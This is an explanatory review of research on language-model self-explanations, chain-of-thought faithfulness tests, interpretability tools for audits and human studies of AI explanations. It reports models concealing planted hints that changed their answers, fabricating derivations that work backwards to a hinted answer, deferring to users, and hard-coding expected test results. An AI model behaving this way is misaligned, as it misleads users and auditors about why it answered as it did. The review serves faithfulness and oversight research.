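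The changed descriptions were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Artificial edits can produce patients who make no medical sense. Edits that change too much test the wrong thing, because the predictor has to guess what facts the model has learned as well as how it reasons. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird outweighs a pea is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill depends on what it has learned about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't mention.

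Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

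Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this variation limited the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B to at most 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured.

Despite these averages, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting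 diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas, the gain was −30.4%, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations.

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers without drawing on any special knowledge of that model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped slightly more for every family. The difference was largest for GPT-5, with a normalised gain of 35.9% from self-explanations and 31.7% from the replacements, and smallest for Gemma 3, with 35.0% and 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, explanations from unrelated models still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

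Explanations may have helped partly because the predictors expected too many changes without them. When the answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b predicted a different one in 35.4% of cases without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Almost any sensible argument for the original answer might have a similar effect. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

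### People, and the choice of changed questions

It is less certain whether these gains carry over to people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation of its answer to the original question. The original questions were yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

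The follow-up questions came from seven sources. Three were language models that wrote questions freely. The other four were controlled changes to the original question: replacing a key term with a related one, changing a quantity word (from "all birds" to "some birds"), adding relevant facts, and reversing an assumption (if France had a president and no king, would the president visit Berlin?).

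| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Related term | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| **Overall** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** | **+2.0** |

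The results on the questions written by language models suggest that the explanations were useless, while those on the added-facts questions suggest a modest benefit. But each row of the table covers 100 questions, so its change is six answers at most. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent, which is too strong because one row shows a fall and another shows no change. Overall, the normalised gain is about 5%. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy justified.

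Participants' written comments help explain the pattern. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. They did little when the follow-up was almost the same question, since people already expected the same answer, or when it changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Sometimes they made predictions worse. One participant abandoned a correct prediction because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that it would call police work dangerous.

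Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. The weaker one gained about 30 points on average and the stronger one about 15. On the questions people had answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The models could apparently decline to guess, because Hong and Roth report how often they guessed. Part of their gain may therefore come from answering more questions, which Hase and Bansal prevent by requiring an answer every time. A large gain for a language model is in any case weak evidence that people will benefit, and all of Mayne and colleagues' predictors were language models.

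### Behaviours found in ordinary conversations

Yes-or-no questions about patients and employees cover little of what language models do. Other tests plant a hint in the prompt, so that the tester knows the cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for puzzling behaviour in ordinary conversations and finds out by experiment what affects it. It works in four steps:

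1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a classifier counts how often the behaviour occurs.
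4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and only investigations with high scores go forward.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not, so Gemma had evidently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

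Karvonen and colleagues take the ground truth from the experiments rather than from the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. For example, renaming the parameters moved the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are hard to spot because each began as an idea the agent thought worth testing. After removing claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once or results that did not recur, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

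### Three interpretability tools

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help with such predictions. In one condition, the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read only the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the others, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The second was a natural language autoencoder, which describes that activity in sentences. The third was a sparse autoencoder, which lists the labelled units most active at a given word.

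The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
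| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for a second model under study, Qwen3 8B, and without the filters on the claims. Allowing more or fewer consultations made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, but it found none.

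The predictor did use the tools, which helped it in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that adding a reminder that chatbots reply in natural language would change this recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25. In the second, Gemma had filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user never mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor decided that the default was irrelevant and wrongly lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32.

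Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure to the tools usually describing both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connecting them. The descriptions that the predictor selected from the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every word in the conversation raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation. Since the descriptions rarely confirmed a cause, the predictor tended to conclude that an edit would have no effect. With the autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

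The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games such as AuditBench, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor must find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it activates concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is already in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which part of the prompt matters.

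The test has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. All three tools read the model's activity, so methods that trace connections through its weights might do better. The predictor could not change the prompt or the activity, since that would amount to running the experiment, and nobody knows how high a score is possible without doing so. Anyone with access to the model can also edit the prompt to check directly how its answer changes. Auditors most need these tools for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model's unstated suspicion that it was being tested influenced its answer. If a tool fails on questions that can be checked, there is less reason to trust it on those that can't, though the two kinds of question may differ.

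The test also supplies the hypothesis and checks only whether it is right, while the developers of natural language autoencoders recommend them mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and may have made the causes easier to guess.

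## Do language models name what drove their own answers?

Suppose a language model reviews a loan application that includes a note saying the branch manager expects a refusal. The model refuses the loan and explains that the applicant has too much debt. If the model approves the same application without the note, then the note caused the refusal, but the explanation didn't mention it. Researchers plant such notes so that they know one cause of an answer and can check whether the model mentions it.

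### The planted-hint test

The test usually has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint in these cases.

If a model switches its answer on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint on 12 of those, its acknowledgment rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, because the tester has no evidence that the hint affected the model's answers to them.

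Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers that never mentioned the order.

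In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The working tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

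Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 exam questions and six types of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of weights, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

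The table gives the rates for five of the hints. It compares the Sonnet judge with a second classifier, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged (Sonnet judge) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
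| Hidden tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a database without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, which covers the top two rows. But the professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one classifier and the highest by the other. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model claims to have worked out the answer independently. The Sonnet judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor, which is closer to what a reader wants to know but harder to determine.

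DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judge applied a broader standard. The model itself may also have changed, so the overall rate isn't good evidence of progress since 2025. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave two models hints on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of switched answers and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

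The rate also depends on whether the tester reads the model's reasoning or its final answer. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and 0.0% of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler possibility is that short replies to multiple-choice questions give few reasons of any kind. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

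### Editing the written reasoning

A second group of tests keeps the question the same and changes the model's written reasoning. If the answer depends on that reasoning, damaging it should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a language model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

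In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and switched its answer from 7.2% to 4.67%, so it clearly used the edited step.

On algebra problems, the model's answer with reasoning differed from its answer without reasoning more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. The model already got 82% to 96% of those science questions right without reasoning, so it had little need for the steps. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning.

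Lanham and colleagues also checked two ways in which written reasoning might help a model through something other than its apparent meaning. Extra text might give the model more room to compute, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise. The exact wording might carry a hidden code, so they paraphrased the reasoning, and performance stayed similar. Each check rules out one kind of unfaithfulness in that model, but they did not treat either as proof of faithfulness.

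Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a simpler edit to 16 newer models. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and, in a separate test, kept only one sentence. The table shows results for four of the models on labelling film reviews as positive or negative and on school mathematics.

| Model | Reviews: deleting a sentence changes the answer | Reviews: one sentence gives the same answer | Maths: deleting a sentence changes the answer | Maths: one sentence gives the same answer |
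|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty's labels for the models' reasoning on reviews, "decorative" for GPT-5.4 and "genuine" for o4-mini, don't follow from the numbers. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences that all pointed to a negative verdict. The model may have used all of them, because deleting one left the others in place, just as clearing the missed payment in the loan model leaves the collections notice.

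The figures for o4-mini are also suspicious, because its match rate of 1.6% is far below chance. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed from a single sentence would match its original answer about half the time. One likely cause is that o4-mini often gave no readable answer to the altered prompt and the scoring counted this as a changed answer.

### Changing a step inside the model

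Another weakness of editing the text is that the model reads the edit, so a changed answer may show only that the model can follow new text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore left the text unchanged and altered the model's internal representation of a reasoning step.

They used puzzles made of invented words. The prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model must follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down the result of each step. For every step, the researchers also prepared a version of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step would lead to a different word. Other facts in the prompt connected that word to a final answer, which they could work out in advance. The experiment then ran as follows:

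1. Run the model on the changed prompt and save its internal activity at the place where it writes the new word.
2. Run it on the original prompt up to the same step.
3. Replace the activity at that step, in one layer, with the saved activity. The visible text still shows the original word.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether its final answer is the one that the new word implies.

The last check makes this test stricter than earlier ones that only measured damage to the network's answers, because scrambling a network's activity can easily produce a wrong answer but is unlikely to produce a particular one.

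In Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, the answer changed to the predicted target in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same activity at a random position. Altering the model's representation of the original fact in the prompt changed the answer to the target in 83% of cases, so changing the written step had nearly as much effect. The effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36, presumably because later text draws on what the earlier layers represent.

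| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal change, all puzzles | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Text edit, all puzzles | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Internal change, two-step puzzles | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Internal change, six-step puzzles | 75–79% | 29.7% |

On matched items, editing the text changed Qwen3-4B's answer 11.4 percentage points more often than the internal change did. The gap was 20.2 points on two-step puzzles and 6.6 on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps, especially on easy problems.

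Part of the gap may come from the internal method, which changes one layer but leaves the original word in place in the layers below, so some information about that word remains. Even altering the fact in the prompt failed 17% of the time. The true overstatement could therefore be smaller than 11 points.

The difference between the two models is harder to dismiss. As the puzzles got longer, the smaller model's answers depended less and less on its written steps, even though the researchers analysed only runs with correct answers. But both models are small and from the same family, and the task was artificial and required written steps, so the result can't establish a general rule about capability.

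### What an unmentioned hint shows

One of the three main objections to planted-hint tests is that they cover a single cause chosen by the tester, while most real causes are unknown. Karvonen and colleagues partly answer this with CHIVE, their system for finding the causes of unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. When they ran it on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched on, they found causes that nobody had planted and the model did not mention.

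In one case, a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 runs, reasoning that it had been a big hit. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. Position mattered most, but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. Selected examples like this one do not show how common such omissions are.

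Another objection is that the test can't measure anything if a model ignores the hints. Anthropic gives this as one reason the test no longer works on its recent Claude models. The test is still usable on many others, since the hints in Young's experiment changed an average of 20.2% to 44.6% of answers, depending on the model. But one hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers in nearly 6,000 attempts. That is about 15 for each of the 12 models, which is too few to calculate a reliable rate. When a model rarely follows hints, the questions on which it does may also be unusual. For example, it may already have been unsure of the answers.

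The most disputed objection is that reasoning can omit the hint and still describe other real causes of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, and would call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their planted-hint test, three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning was affecting the answer.

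They also tried sampling more than one piece of reasoning for each question. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it reached about 90% for Gemma 3 4B. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves out the hint for lack of space. The calculation does not require that. If each sample has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

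1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The figure rises with more samples regardless of the reason for the omissions, and a user normally reads only one sample. In the small models, extra samples made little difference for hints in hidden tags or visual marks.

Their most direct evidence separates two ways a hint can affect the answer. Let p(input, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The old reasoning comes from the prompt without the hint, and the new reasoning comes from the prompt with the hint but does not mention the hint.

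direct effect = p(with hint, old reasoning) − p(without hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(without hint, new reasoning) − p(without hint, old reasoning)

The professor hint had an indirect effect reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, meaning that the hint changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer.

This shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that it was truthful. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, and a trace of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing the intermediate value 0.8 so that the steps would lead to 4. If someone inserted this derivation into a prompt without the hint, it could easily push the model towards 4. The derivation would then have an indirect effect even though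 it misrepresents where the answer came from.

Barez and colleagues expect a model to report only the causes that were critical to its answer, not every internal calculation. A hint that reverses the answer is one of those causes. If an auditor wants to know whether a model deferred to its user, omitting the hint is a failure even if the rest of the reasoning is accurate. The hint test does not show whether the model used a particular step, so intervening on that step is more useful to an engineer who wants to know that.

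### Training models to report causes

Training can make models mention hints far more often. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran a model on questions with and without a hint. A second model read the reasoning from the hinted version and predicted the first model's answer to the version without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training then rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions and penalised reasoning that did not.

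A model could game a simple count of mentions by blaming the hint every time. Hase and Potts therefore combined the share of influential hints that the second model detected with the share of harmless ones that it correctly dismissed:

score = √(share detected × share correctly dismissed)

A model scores zero if it always says the hint drove its answer or if it never does. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points, far more than asking for greater reasoning effort did. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's doughnut and suggested it was not. After training, the model first argued that eating it was wrong, then said it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

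The model was now open about deferring to the user's opinion, but it still deferred. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a problem of consistency between what a model does and how it describes itself. In their view, training can either make the description match the behaviour, as Hase and Potts did, or make the model answer as it would without the user's opinion.

The gain was much smaller for hints that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking it incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score on these rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts also trained models on general questions, where the changed version might ask about a different object or reverse "most" to "least". Prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points. This is on a different scale from the hint scores, so the comparison is inexact, but the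 gain is small by any measure. On two of the four datasets, it came from changes in the model's answers, not from better reasoning. Training on either hints or general questions did not help with the other.

Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and instead weaken the direct path from the prompt to the answer during training. For example, they let the prompt influence the answer only through the reasoning. They report that models then revealed shortcuts more often, such as hard-coding the expected test results.

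Karvonen and colleagues got wider generalisation by training on CHIVE's experiments. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change its behaviour, then trained it on the measured result. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both improved their predictions on conversations from a source not used in training. On these conversations, they roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same text without special training. Both Qwen models also improved at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training did not target hints.

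These models answered yes-or-no questions about an edit someone else had proposed. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. In one test, a user gave an opinion on a moral question, and the researchers later asked the model why it had given its answer. The table shows how often each model's explanation cited the user's opinion, over 150 cases of each kind.

| Model | Opinion changed the answer | Opinion matched the answer the model gave anyway |
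|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining the same answers | 100% | 100% |

The smaller model learned to name the opinion as a reason for its answer almost regardless of whether the opinion had affected it. A test that counted only how often the model acknowledged the opinion when it had switched the answer would have recorded a rise from 1% to 84% and missed this problem. Only the larger model learned to distinguish answers the opinion had affected from those it had not, and it still made many mistakes. On ordinary conversations, explanations from the trained models helped weaker language models predict the effect of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

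The successful prediction training also did not appear to give models special access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on experiments about themselves and about each other. Qwen learned to predict Llama as well as Llama learned to predict itself, and the same was true with the models swapped.

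## Do explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

Few users need to predict how a model would answer a changed question. A loan officer who sees a model's denial beside an applicant's file, for example, has to decide whether to accept the denial. An explanation helps with that decision if it leads people to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

### Counting right and wrong predictions separately

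Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group of users sees only the predictions, and another group also sees explanations.

| | Prediction only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 70 | 77 |
| Error-catching rate | 50% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.5% | 57.5% |

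A correct judgment is either accepting a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of prediction equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right predictions accepted + share of wrong predictions rejected)

The explanations made users more willing to accept both right and wrong predictions, so they caught half as many errors. The number of correct judgments still rose from 70 to 77, because most predictions were right. A researcher who reported only that total would miss the drop in errors caught and conclude that the explanations worked.

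The total also depends on how often the model is right. In this example, explanations add 15 percentage points on right predictions and cost 25 on wrong ones. If the model is right a share r of the time, the total changes by

15r − 25(1 − r)

which is positive only if r is above 62.5%. The same explanations, with the same users, would look helpful beside a good model and harmful beside a poor one.

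A user who accepted every prediction would make 80 correct judgments and catch no errors. If there are only two possible answers, a person using the model does better than the model alone only if they reject more wrong predictions than right ones. In the example, users without explanations rejected 10 wrong and 20 right predictions, and users with explanations rejected 5 wrong and 8 right ones, so both groups would have made more correct judgments by accepting every prediction.

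Balanced accuracy is not always the right summary, since it weights both kinds of error equally and missing a melanoma is worse than removing a harmless mole. If researchers report the results for right and wrong predictions separately, readers can apply their own weights.

A study also needs a condition in which people see the prediction without an explanation. Otherwise, comparing people who have no AI with people who see an explained prediction mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an experiment in which five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with the system than without it, but none of them saw the predictions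 without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

### Early experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two or eight features, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output (simulatability). But people who could see the model's formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because the extra information overloaded them.

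In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the model's predictions than without them, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

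In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to judge the likely causes of acute respiratory failure from descriptions of patients. Each clinician saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, and a randomly chosen group also saw heat maps explaining the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant, so there was no clear evidence that the heat maps protected clinicians from the biased model.

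### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one, 623 lay people received a short lesson on melanoma and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of each person's images.

One group of participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

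The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis and told it to list visible reasons for that diagnosis, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so its texts did not explain how the classifier worked.

The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's output after judging an image by themselves. The last column shows the change in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the changes for right and wrong predictions.

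| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong | All images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | −3.0 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| Text by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | −3.9 |

Of the explanations, the text led to the highest overall accuracy but the lowest accuracy when the AI was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, it raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. With these figures, the text would raise overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. A more accurate AI would therefore increase the overall gain from the text without helping anyone catch an error.

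The widening gap between right and wrong predictions was statistically significant, though neither the 4.8 nor the 6.5 was significant by itself. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) gives matching main figures for the journal version, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% with the text.

Averaged over the four displays, people's accuracy on the skin images rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, almost entirely because they recognised more harmless moles. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

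Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who read text explanations gained about 9 points more than those who saw similar photographs, and over 11 points more than those who saw a heat map. Participants evidently couldn't tell good texts from bad ones.

Even when the explanation had a high rating, the text lowered accuracy by 12 points more than the heat map did if the AI was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, and the text mentioned that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some benign moles are asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely contained made-up signs. More often, the signs were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph.

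### Doctors diagnosing skin conditions

In the other experiment, which set a harder task, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with auto-completion from a list of 445 skin diseases. On the four main diseases, the AI was right about eight of the ten images each doctor saw.

Without AI, the doctors' leading diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The table shows the gain from each display in percentage points, then compares each explanation with the prediction alone.

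| Shown to physicians | Gain over no AI | AI right: difference from prediction only | AI wrong: difference from prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 | | |
| Heat map | +21.6 | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | −4.8 | +3.9 |
| Text by GPT-4V | +17.7 | −10.0 | +2.8 |

Explanations made doctors slightly less accurate when the AI was right and slightly more accurate when it was wrong, the reverse of the pattern for lay people. But none of the differences in the last two columns was statistically significant. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The averages are consistent with this, but randomly assigning doctors to four displays in two orders left only about 19 in each group.

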